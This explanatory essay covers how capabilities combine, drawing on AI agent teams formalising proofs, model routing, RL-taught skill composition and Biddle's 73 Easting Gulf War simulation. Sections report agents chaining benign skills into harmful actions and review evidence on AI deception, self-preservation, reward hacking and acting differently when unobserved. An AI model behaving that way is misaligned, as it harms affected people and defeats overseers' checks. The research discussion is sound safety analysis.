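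These figures don't show how much the agents' organisation contributed, because the model was also more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. People chose the problems, moved the agents and spread the ideas, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. Scientific American credits two human mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with the earlier idea of using the outside force to break the equations. OpenAI says anonymised data from other mathematicians' use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

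Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem shows more clearly what organisation can do. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the task was to write a complete version in Lean. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform for shared proofs.

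Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain that when agents edit shared files, their changes interfere with each other, and Lean has to recheck everything that depends on each change. Prove2Me stores every theorem as a separate statement that nobody can alter, and stores the proofs separately. An agent can prove a hard theorem by assuming several easier ones, which then become open tasks for other agents. The platform accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it proves exactly the stated theorem. A dependency graph shows which tasks remain, so no agent has to remember the whole project.

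The system still depends on good statements, since agents can waste days on a false one. Other agents usually checked a statement before work on it began, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false ones early. People wrote no mathematics during the run except the one-line statement of the goal, although they sometimes commented on priorities. The agents also adapted 106 files from earlier human-led projects.

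The failures before the switch suggest that the agents needed a better way to share their work. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, goes further and calls the result evidence that agents' environments matter as much as the models. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because Anthropic doesn't report giving the old arrangement the same time and tokens, and the final proof reuses work from the failed attempts, which makes up about 7% of it, excluding boilerplate.

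Anthropic later repeated the proof without Prove2Me, as described by Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The two runs differed in almost every respect:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
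| Coordination | Prove2Me | A shared database and code repository, with one lead and 999 helpers |
| Mathematical help | Occasional comments on priorities | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch and 47 lemmas already proved |

The second run shows that Prove2Me is not necessary, at least for a newer model with a head start. The run used fewer tokens, but the better model and the ready-made lemmas could explain that, so it does not show that a larger team is more efficient. Hardware can also limit team size, regardless of how well the agents cooperate. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Using separate machines solved that problem.

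### How much comes from working together?

A researcher measuring the effect of organisation would have to keep the model, the starting material and the total tokens fixed, and change only how the agents work together. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports such a comparison on smaller tasks. An organisation in which a model could hire eight agents beat a single agent on 11 benchmarks. When the researchers made the single agent write as many tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the combined gain. Eight agents working in isolation, with another copy of the model choosing among their answers, also came close to the organisation's accuracy. On KellyBench, where an agent manages a pot of money, the organisation lost about 23% and the single agent lost 4%.

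*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require linking several facts. With the same number of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat five kinds of team, unless the single agents had trouble using everything in their context. Much of the teams' advantage in ordinary comparisons therefore comes from using more tokens.

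This doesn't mean one agent could have replaced the mathematicians' teams of agents. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century, so teams save time even when they don't save tokens. Large projects may also gain more from organisation than short questions do. Planned Obsolescence argues that an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among several people, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project usually has parts that different people can do at once.

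A matched run with one agent would therefore be impractical for Navier–Stokes. A more realistic comparison would give 10,000 agents the same model and budget but prevent them from communicating, and use Lean to check any complete proof. If they also succeeded, the number of attempts would explain the result better than the exchange of ideas.

### Are pools of different models underestimated?

A team can also combine models with different strengths. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, argue that benchmarks greatly understate what existing models can do together. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, and compared the best single model on each benchmark with an ideal router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The ideal router cut the error rate by an average of 54%. When they also ran the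 models several times and kept a correct answer whenever there was one, the reduction reached 82%.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that benchmarks miss "82% of model performance" is misleading. The 82% is a reduction in errors, which can mean a small change in performance when there are few errors to begin with. On one set of Python problems, the ideal router raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.5%, cutting errors by 80%. On the much harder TerminalBench, it raised accuracy from 40.8% to 49.0%, cutting errors by 14%. Average accuracy across all 16 benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which is still a useful gain and removes 36% of the average error.

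Fowler and colleagues correct a serious flaw in earlier estimates, which picked the best model for each question from a handful of runs. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After ten runs each, the luckiest will on average have been right about 79% of the time, so choosing the best observed score makes that model look better than the others when it isn't. The researchers instead estimate each model's underlying chance of success, and find that the uncorrected method inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%.

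Even with the correction, the ideal router isn't available in practice, because a real router has to predict from the question alone which model will get it right. Of the four routers that captured at most 9% of the possible gain in Chen's study, two did worse than always using the best single model. Another, a language model given a description of every model's strengths, chose the best single model every time. Chen's explanation is that the wording of a question carries little information about which model will succeed when the leading ones disagree.

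The 82% figure depends on an even stronger assumption, a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing. With such a judge, 21 models guessing at random on four-option questions would appear to solve

1 − 0.75²¹ ≈ 99.8%

of them. The assumption is closest to reality for code with thorough tests, and furthest from it for medical or factual questions. Voting is a weak substitute. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) found that, in several of its tests, the accuracy of majority voting levelled off or fluctuated as the number of answers grew, whereas a method that tried to refute individual claims improved more steadily.

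Systems that combine models' work can still do better than simple routers. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained to direct a team of stronger ones, choosing which to use, how they communicate and when to merge their work. Sakana reports that the system matches and in many cases beats the best publicly accessible models on coding, reasoning and science benchmarks. The system can build new answers from several models' work, so it is not limited by Chen's ceiling, which applies to selecting among finished answers. That ability also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the models' different strengths and how much from the extra work they do on each task.

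## Do known skills combine into new capabilities?

Sakana's system combines abilities that belong to different models. A single model also has many abilities that it learned separately, and testing them one at a time may not show what it can do with several at once. Researchers need to know what a model learned in training to find out whether it can combine its own skills. When different parts of a system hold the abilities, researchers have to watch what passes between the parts, because the system may be able to combine those abilities even if the models inside have learned nothing new.

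### The counting argument

The number of ways to choose three skills from a list of 100 is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700.

A large body of training text might contain examples of 10,000 individual skills. But those skills form about 400 trillion groups of four, far too many for any training text to cover. A model that can handle even a tenth of these groups must have learned to combine skills in ways it never saw in training.

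Arora and Goyal (2023) used this argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* and added a prediction about scale. They treat text as a collection of short pieces, each of which requires a random set of skills to understand. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about pieces that require it, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on pieces that require both. If the pieces are joined in pairs, a joined piece contains a mistake when either half does, so the share of pieces with mistakes at most doubles. A larger model that makes half as many mistakes offsets this doubling, and the theory guarantees it at least as much competence at pairs of skills as it guaranteed the smaller model at single skills. At the time, training at ten times the scale roughly halved the avoidable part of a model's prediction error. Each tenfold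 increase should therefore double the number of skills that a model can combine.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that text combines skills at random. Real writers combine skills in familiar patterns, and Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their measure of competence does not cover text unlike the training data. The theory is therefore of little help to an evaluator worried about an unusual combination of skills.

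Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills and 100 uncommon topics, then asked models to write a few sentences about a randomly chosen topic using several randomly chosen skills. One task was to write about sewing using a metaphor, a red herring and a simple logical deduction. Most models struggled with three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined the skills and topic in a way that did not appear in the training text.

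The logic of such an estimate is simple. If a model succeeds on a share *s* of random combinations, and at most a share *c* of them appeared in training, then at least

(*s* − *c*) / *s*

of its successes are new combinations. The follow-up paper *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) puts the threshold for five skills at 11%, so a model that succeeds 15% of the time would owe at least 4 in every 15 successes to new combinations. But OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training text secret, so *c* is itself an estimate, and a modest error in it would change the conclusion.

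These results are now out of date, and they concern an easy kind of combination. A sentence can contain a metaphor and a red herring without either depending on the other, but in many useful tasks each step uses the result of the previous one. *Faith and Fate*, also from 2023, found that language models often failed at such tasks, including multiplying long numbers, and that accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps grew. That result is out of date too, since a current model can run code to multiply the numbers.

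*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar weakness in maths after reinforcement learning. After training on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. The training never included such problems, so it never rewarded the models for combining the skills.

### Can reinforcement learning teach composition?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested what happens when the training does include such problems. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order, and taught each one to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They then trained copies of the model in different ways and tested them on nested functions, where the output of one is the input of the next. The reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer. The success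 rates were:

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation of the model's own correct answers on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If it had applied them one after the other with that reliability, it would have solved 81% of the pairs, so it mostly struggled to combine them. The copy that practised pairs also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, so it had learned something more general.

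The researchers had to rule out that training had merely uncovered a skill the model already had. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did. They showed the model the definitions only while it was producing examples of single functions, and removed them before training on those examples. They also divided the functions into two groups, then trained the model on pairs from one group and tested it on pairs from the other, so memorised pairs could not explain the results. The first two rows of the table show that neither more practice nor training on the same problems with a different method was enough.

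Yuan and colleagues also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up with the trained one given more attempts. It did on problems with one or two functions, but on problems with five, the gap widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

This check is weaker than it looks because the gap can also widen when training makes a very rare success more common. Suppose a model solves a problem on 0.01% of attempts before training and 4% afterwards. The gap is about 4 points with one attempt. With 1,024 attempts, the original model succeeds at least once about 10% of the time and the trained model almost always does, so the gap is about 90 points. The original model would need tens of thousands of attempts to catch up.

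The model's mistakes are better evidence of a change. Before the training on pairs, it ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to three-function problems and misinterpreted it in more than a third. Afterwards, it never ignored the nesting, and 55% of its answers went wrong because it carried out a single function incorrectly.

Training on nested string functions also improved the model's performance on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Its accuracy on three-number problems rose from about 17% to 35%, although it had practised no Countdown during reinforcement learning. A copy that had never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely, so learning to compose helped only when the model already had the skills to be combined.

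However, Llama's earlier training included a great deal of computer code, which is full of nested functions. The experiment shows that the model learned to nest these particular functions reliably, but nesting in general was probably not new to it.

### An experiment with a known starting point

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this doubt by training a small model from scratch on data they had generated themselves. The data consisted of chains of symbol replacements, with one rule applied at each step. If the rules let "ae" become "c" and "bc" become "a", for example, a model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens. They made the harder problems too long to solve one rule at a time, so the model had to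 find shortcuts that were not in the original data, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. With about 33,000 failures and no successes, its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, even though its training had included only easier ones. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check every step. The model first became better at single replacements, then began to merge them into valid shortcuts, and later reused the same shortcuts on other problems. A copy trained by imitation also invented shortcuts, but many were invalid. In imitation training, the model learns to copy every step of a successful answer, including wrong steps that happened to do no harm, whereas reinforcement learning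 also involves comparing successes with failures.

The original data also mattered, because the shortcuts appeared only if it often contained several reductions in a row. When the researchers kept reductions equally common but spread them out, the model learned hardly any shortcuts. A test of single replacements might not have distinguished the two starting models, even though one was much closer to the new ability.

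The same thing happened in Qwen3-4B, a language model the researchers trained to simplify logic circuits. Reinforcement learning let it solve 57 of 160 problems that were too long for step-by-step solutions, with 16 attempts at each. Before that training, it rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that its training had never required, correctly simplifying "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X in seven of nine circuits. This is hard to explain as memorisation, although the shortcut closely resembled others the model had learned.

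### Why other experiments disagree

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Its model had learned separate arithmetic skills, but reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts did not improve its performance. When the earlier training had included some two-part examples, the same reinforcement learning helped substantially. The two papers' results probably differ because reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, so a model that always fails on longer problems has nothing to learn from. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could already solve some of the time.

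This explanation fits several other results. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training on two-part maths problems raised accuracy on three-part ones from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *From Atomic to Composite* tested models on combining remembered facts with new information in the prompt. Models that learned from worked examples scored 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed the gap, but only if the model had first mastered the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that practising the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

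The number of skills a problem requires is only a rough guide to its difficulty. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree and finds that models learned to solve problems that split into two similar halves before those that form a long, lopsided chain. Models remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes even when the trees were equally deep. Testing that a model can combine four skills in one pattern therefore doesn't establish that it can do so in another.

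Combining skills also has limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on tasks that combined features in new ways, such as a moving box with gravity, but stayed near zero on tasks that required a different kind of solution. The paper suggests that code makes combination easy because a programmer can often join two working modules without inventing a new line of reasoning.

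All these experiments used small models or artificial tasks, because researchers can rarely find out what data a leading model was trained on. They show that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills under the right conditions, but not how much of the leading models' progress comes from learning to do this.

### Abilities held by different parts

A system can combine abilities without any such learning. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, studied agent skills, add-on packages that let an agent do particular jobs. Reviewers usually check each package separately. The researchers built 150 cases in a simulated environment, each pairing a skill that only looks up information with one that takes actions, and ran each case five times per condition on nine models. A run counted as harmful only if the agent changed something in the simulation,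 acting on the target it had found with the first skill.

The harmful outcome never occurred with the look-up skill alone and occurred in 1.4% of runs with the action skill alone. With both skills and an ordinary request, it occurred in an average of 33.6% of runs. Instructing the agent to use both skills raised the average only to 35.9%, so models that completed the sequence mostly did so without being told to.

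The near-zero rates for separate skills are less informative than they seem. The scoring requires the agent to find a target and then act on it, which is almost impossible with only one of the skills. This is the conjunction in Spera's small example, built into the test. What the experiment adds is how often real models complete the conjunction when they can, and here the differences are very large:

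| Model | Harmful outcomes with both skills |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% |

Only Gemini was close to the average of 33.6%. Two packages that a reviewer could approve with little risk for one model could cause harm in nine out of ten runs with another. Changing from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 increased the rate elevenfold, so a safety check on the packages may no longer be valid after the model is updated.

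The table probably reflects willingness more than ability. Claude Opus 4.5 could surely look something up and then act on it, and Xie and colleagues describe the models with low rates as more resistant. A low score therefore doesn't prove a system lacks the capability. The simulation also left out the permissions and monitoring that a real company might use, so the rates don't estimate how often such harm happens in practice.

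Reviewing 100 skills one at a time takes 100 reviews, but an agent with those skills can use one and then another in 9,900 ways. Xie and colleagues estimate the overall risk with the same formula as for repeated attempts, counting these paths between skills instead of attempts. If each path had a one in 10,000 risk of leading to harm, the chance that at least one does would be 63% under this formula. They present the formula as a way to account for risk and don't claim that paths fail independently. If most of the risk lay in a few related paths, the formula would greatly overstate the danger, and a reviewer could remove much of the risk by restricting a few powerful skills.

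### When researchers test dangerous properties separately

Evidence about losing control of AI has the same gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues judged how well each study measured its property and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence as weakly plausible for six properties, speculative for autonomous replication, and weakly implausible for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). The ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, and cover models released up to mid-2025.

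The review lists as a limitation that it assesses each property individually and does not model their combined effect. Seven studies of deception and two of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, may involve different models in different settings. Adding up their findings would overstate the risk if no single system had both properties. But separate tests could understate the risk if a model deceives only when it detects that it is unobserved, because it could look harmless in a deception test that gives no sign of this.

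Even good estimates of how likely each property is would not be enough to work out how likely a system is to have all of them. Suppose that loss of control required all eight properties and that each had a 50% chance of being present in a future system. The chance of having all eight would be about 0.4% (0.5⁸) if they were independent, but 50% if they all arose from the same change in the model. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they run the separate tests on the same systems and record which properties occur together.

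### What would count as a new capability?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a new reasoning strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model could not solve before. Critics of the claim that reinforcement learning teaches new skills argue that it mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent. Part of this disagreement is about what "new" means. If nothing made of known parts counted as new, no proof would be new, because every proof consists of accepted logical steps. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was new because nobody had found that sequence of steps, although Lean could check each step by fixed rules.

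A more useful standard is whether the model has acquired a new, reliable procedure that it can apply to cases it has not practised. Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment meets this standard best, because they knew the original training data, checked every step and saw the model reuse its shortcuts on harder problems. Yuan and colleagues' result probably meets it too, although it is less clear what their model had learned earlier. Skill-Mix provides weaker evidence, because a model can produce an unfamiliar combination of words without using a new procedure. In Xie and colleagues' study, the models did nothing new by this standard, and the harmful outcome was new only for the system as a whole.

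Whether a capability is new or was merely rare can matter less to users than whether they can check the model's answers. A user who can check them can already get a rare success by retrying, so training that makes success common mainly saves money. For a user who can't, the same training turns a model that is nearly always wrong into one that is usually right.

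## What did the Gulf War simulations show about weapons and skill?

The components tested in the AI experiments described so far were usually models, but military planners have to judge weapons. In the 1990s, most of their methods for predicting combat compared the numbers and technical characteristics of each side's equipment. Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that such methods can give badly wrong predictions of what an army will achieve. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led Coalition lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops while driving Iraq's army out of Kuwait. That loss rate, fewer than one in 3,000, was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967.

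All the published forecasts of Coalition casualties were far too high. The best was wrong by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six, and most by a factor of more than ten. Some official projections were reportedly too high by a factor of more than 200. According to Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, some forecasters went beyond counting weapons and used Israel's 1967 victory as their model, but even that one-sided war was a poor guide.

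After the war, most analysts credited the Coalition's advanced technology, while others pointed to Iraqi weaknesses such as low morale and poor training. Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, thought the explanation was an interaction between weapons and skill. To test this, he refought one battle in a computer simulation under different conditions.

### The battle and its reconstruction

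On 26 February 1991, three troops (company-sized units) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment were scouting ahead of the main force in a sandstorm when they ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The battle that followed is called 73 Easting, after a line on the map. One troop, with 9 M1 tanks and 12 more lightly armoured Bradley fighting vehicles, hit 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and suffered about 600 casualties. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

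The Iraqis fought back. Some infantry stayed hidden until the Americans had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind. After dark, the brigade counterattacked in several waves.

Researchers then collected an unusually full record of the battle. *73 Easting* (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992) describes how they walked the battlefield, interviewed participants and went through the records, including radio traffic. According to Defense Media Network, they also mapped every Iraqi wreck and retraced the movement of each American vehicle. They replayed the reconstructed battle on SIMNET, a network of combat simulators, where a viewer could stop it and watch from any vehicle. When participants saw something that did not fit their memory or the other evidence, the researchers worked out a correction with them.

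In *73 Easting Battle Replication*, Christenson and Zirkle (1992), two of Biddle's colleagues at IDA, entered this record into Janus, an Army simulation that can represent every vehicle separately. They positioned 91 Iraqi and 65 American armoured fighting vehicles to within about five metres. They expected to have to adjust the model to get American losses as low as the real ones, but the simulated losses were close to the real ones without adjustment.

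### Refighting the battle

Biddle's own runs, also in Janus, varied five factors. Two were Iraqi errors. The Republican Guard had parked its vehicles behind piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground, and its forward observers had failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. Two were American technologies: thermal sights, which detect heat and so let crews see through a sandstorm, and the systems that gave the Coalition control of the air. The fifth was the American formation, which was compact in the real battle. Biddle stretched it to a depth of about 30 kilometres to imitate poorly trained troops.

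These are the simulated American losses:

| Change from the real battle | Iraqi errors that remain | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | Both | 2 |
| Iraqis receive a warning | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in | No warning | 5 |
| Iraqis dig in and receive a warning | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both | 16 |
| No thermal sights, Iraqis receive a warning | Poor positions | 39 |
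| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Both | 40 |
| Strung-out US formation | Both | More than 25 |

If the Iraqis dig in but have no warning, American losses rise from 2 vehicles to 5. If they have a warning but don't dig in, American losses stay at 2. If these effects were additive, correcting both errors would also bring American losses to 5. In the simulation, correcting both raises them to almost 50, more than 70% of the American force, and reduces Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. The interaction therefore accounts for about 48 − 3 − 0 = 45 of the American losses. An analyst who corrected one error at a time would have concluded that Iraqi tactics hardly mattered.

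The table shows a second interaction, between the warning and the thermal sights. Warning the Iraqis makes no difference when the Americans have the sights, but raises American losses from 16 to 39 vehicles when they don't. Taking away the sights therefore increases American losses by 14 vehicles if the Iraqis are surprised and by 37 if they are warned.

### Why correcting one error achieved so little

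Western armies dig a ramp for each tank. At the deep end, only the commander's hatch is above ground. When the commander sees a target, the driver moves up the ramp until the gun can fire. Christenson and Zirkle estimate that in the sandstorm, ordinary sights reached 400 to 600 metres at most and thermal sights 1,500 metres or more. At long range, Iraqi crews dug in this way would therefore see nothing and stay below ground, where the Americans could not shoot at them. The fight would begin only once the Iraqis were close enough to see the Americans, which would cancel most of the advantage of the thermal sights.

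The real Iraqi positions had the opposite effect. The sand piled in front of each vehicle was the only distinctive feature in a flat landscape, visible from thousands of metres away, and it offered almost no protection. American crews saw their rounds pass through the sand and the vehicle behind it, then continue into the distance.

The warning mattered because weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews that their vehicles were the main targets, so they spent much of their time in shelters instead. Many mistook the first explosions at 73 Easting for another air raid and stayed under cover or left their vehicles to find it. In one troop's sector, the first observed return fire came about 18 minutes after first contact with the main Iraqi line. A warning, even a single word over the radio, would have put the crews back in their vehicles.

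Either error alone let the Americans destroy the tanks. If the tanks were on the surface, the Americans could use thermal sights to destroy them from far away, whether or not anyone was inside. If the tanks were dug in but empty, the Americans could drive up and destroy them at close range. To hurt the attackers, the Iraqis needed tanks that were both hidden and manned, just as both capabilities are needed in Spera's smallest example.

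The runs with 39 and 40 losses fit this account. In the first, a warning brings the Iraqi crews back to their vehicles, and in the second, there is no air threat to keep them out. In both, the Americans face manned Iraqi tanks on the surface without thermal sights, and their losses are nearly the same. This shows that the model behaves as Biddle says, but not that the real battle would have.

American skill also mattered. To avoid losses, the attackers had to destroy nearly all the defenders before getting close enough for the survivors to see them. A strung-out force arrives in small groups, each of which can destroy many tanks at long range but too few to avoid losses.

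### Evidence from outside the simulation

The US Marines' record suggests that better ground weapons do not explain the Coalition's low losses. The Marines mostly had M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the M1's thermal sights, larger gun and advanced armour. They still lost fewer tanks than the Army, even as a share of their strength, and their opponents included Iraqi heavy divisions that fought back.

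This comparison also looks like a problem for Biddle, because the Marines did well without much of the technology he considers necessary. He answers that they benefited from air supremacy. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front had nobody in them, so an old tank was good enough. That is plausible, but it allows either air or ground technology to qualify as "advanced technology", which makes it harder to find a case that would count against the theory.

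At the Army's National Training Center in California, American units with M1 tanks fight mock battles against a highly trained opposing force with simulated T-72s. Over hundreds of battles, the opposing force has almost always won. Superior weapons therefore don't guarantee success, let alone success with very few losses. But the visiting units may well be less skilled than their opponents, so the exercises don't show what better weapons achieve when skill is equal.

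Biddle tests the other simple explanation, Iraqi incompetence, against earlier wars. In 1967, Arab armies with about 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At that rate, the Iraqi armour that survived the bombing and fought back would have destroyed at least 160 Coalition vehicles, but it destroyed about 40. Biddle doubts that the gap in skill was much wider in 1991 than in 1967, but he admits that nobody had measured it, so this assumption is the weakest step in his argument.

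### What Biddle concluded

Biddle concludes that the Coalition's historically low losses required both advanced technology and a large imbalance in skill. He expects that without the Iraqi errors, Coalition casualties would have reached or exceeded the prewar forecasts despite the new weapons. Without the new weapons, the same errors would have done the Iraqis much less harm, just as similar errors had done less harm to earlier armies. The Americans also had to be skilled enough to take advantage of the errors.

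Biddle then suggests more generally that new technology may act as a wedge, widening the gap between skilled and unskilled armies while changing little between armies of equal skill. This idea became part of a later theory of force employment. The simulation supports the first half of the idea better than the second. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, but he describes eight, and none has a skilled defence facing an attacker without the technology. The runs therefore can't show how much the technology helps against a skilled defender. It would help very little if American losses in the missing case were also about 50, but it would still help if all the American vehicles were lost.

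The conclusion also doesn't depend on the Coalition having better weapons than Iraq. Biddle suspects that the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had owned American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. In a related simulation, Christenson and Zirkle gave the Iraqis thermal sights, and the Iraqis destroyed nearly two American vehicles for each one they lost. But crews in Janus perform to American standards unless the analyst programs them to make mistakes, so this run shows what the sights would do for competent crews and doesn't refute Biddle's guess.

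The same experiments showed another interaction, between the direction Iraqi vehicles faced and the sights they had. Many of the vehicles had not been facing the attack. Turning them all west, toward the attack, made little difference with ordinary sights, because their crews still could not see far enough. When they had thermal sights, turning them west led to the loss of nearly every American vehicle.

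### The dispute over the explanation

In 1997 the journal *International Security*, which had published Biddle's article, printed three critiques. According to Biddle's reply, Daryl Press argued that technology and skill were each enough to produce the outcome, so neither was necessary. Press cited the battle at Burqan, where Marines without the most advanced equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack without loss, as evidence that skill was enough. He also cited Wadi Al Batin, where American tanks won at short range. He thought the M1's armour made it nearly invulnerable at that range, whatever the defenders' skill.

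Biddle replied that Burqan was the wrong kind of battle because the Marines there were mostly defending. An army normally loses much less when defending than when attacking prepared positions, which is what the Coalition did in most of its ground fighting. Press had pointed out that the Marines also counterattacked, but Biddle said they struck Iraqis who were moving or still assembling.

Biddle's reply is stronger on Wadi Al Batin. At least 76 T-72s, firing from stationary positions at point-blank range, scored between 4 and 11 hits on American tanks. Such poor shooting doesn't show what a skilled defender could do. The Iraqis also destroyed four M1s with hits on their thinner side or rear armour, so the tank was vulnerable to shots that skilled defenders deliberately look for.

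Press and Biddle were also explaining different outcomes. Press asked why the war was one-sided, and Biddle asked why Coalition losses were less than a tenth of those in earlier one-sided wars. Biddle accepts that skill alone produced a one-sided victory in 1967. So it is possible that either better weapons or greater skill would have been enough for the Coalition to win easily, but that it needed both to win with so few deaths.

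Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle's analysis rested almost entirely on a computer reconstruction of one brief engagement. Biddle replied that the simulation took up about 8 of the article's 40 pages, and that he had used it only to test a theory he had developed from other evidence. His description of the article is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because only the simulation changes one factor while keeping everything else the same. The estimated size of the interaction between weapons and skill therefore depends on it.

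A third critic, Thomas Keaney, thought 73 Easting unrepresentative because the Iraqis had seldom massed in such numbers. Biddle replied that the battle involved only about 100 of the 1,200 or more armoured vehicles that Iraq had placed in the path of the American advance, and that the other battles against this force ended similarly. At Medina Ridge, for example, an American brigade destroyed the armour of an Iraqi brigade of about equal size in 40 minutes while suffering no casualties.

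Keaney, like Mahnken and Watts, attributed much of the Iraqis' incompetence to the bombing. If they were right, Coalition technology would have caused the gap in skill, and skill would not be a separate factor. Biddle pointed out that Iraqi troops had performed little better in the 1980s against Iran, which posed no serious air threat. He also asked how bombing could have made engineers forget how to prepare a position for a tank. He did, however, attribute the empty vehicles to the bombing.

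In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, Press later argued against the air power explanation too, using the four-day ground campaign to claim that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" to defeat Iraq. This supports Biddle against Keaney but weakens Biddle's account of the Marines, which depends on air power. Here too, though, defeating Iraq is easier to explain than defeating it with so few losses.

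### How much can a simulation prove?

The largest number in Biddle's table depends on how the analyst represents a dug-in tank. In its own simulations, the Army assumed that the tank's hull was below ground but its turret always showed. Its results were much closer to Biddle's results with only one error corrected. Biddle considers the Army's version only a partial improvement in Iraqi tactics, and the ramp is indeed standard Western practice. Still, the near-50 figure applies only to tanks that can stay completely hidden until their crews see a target.

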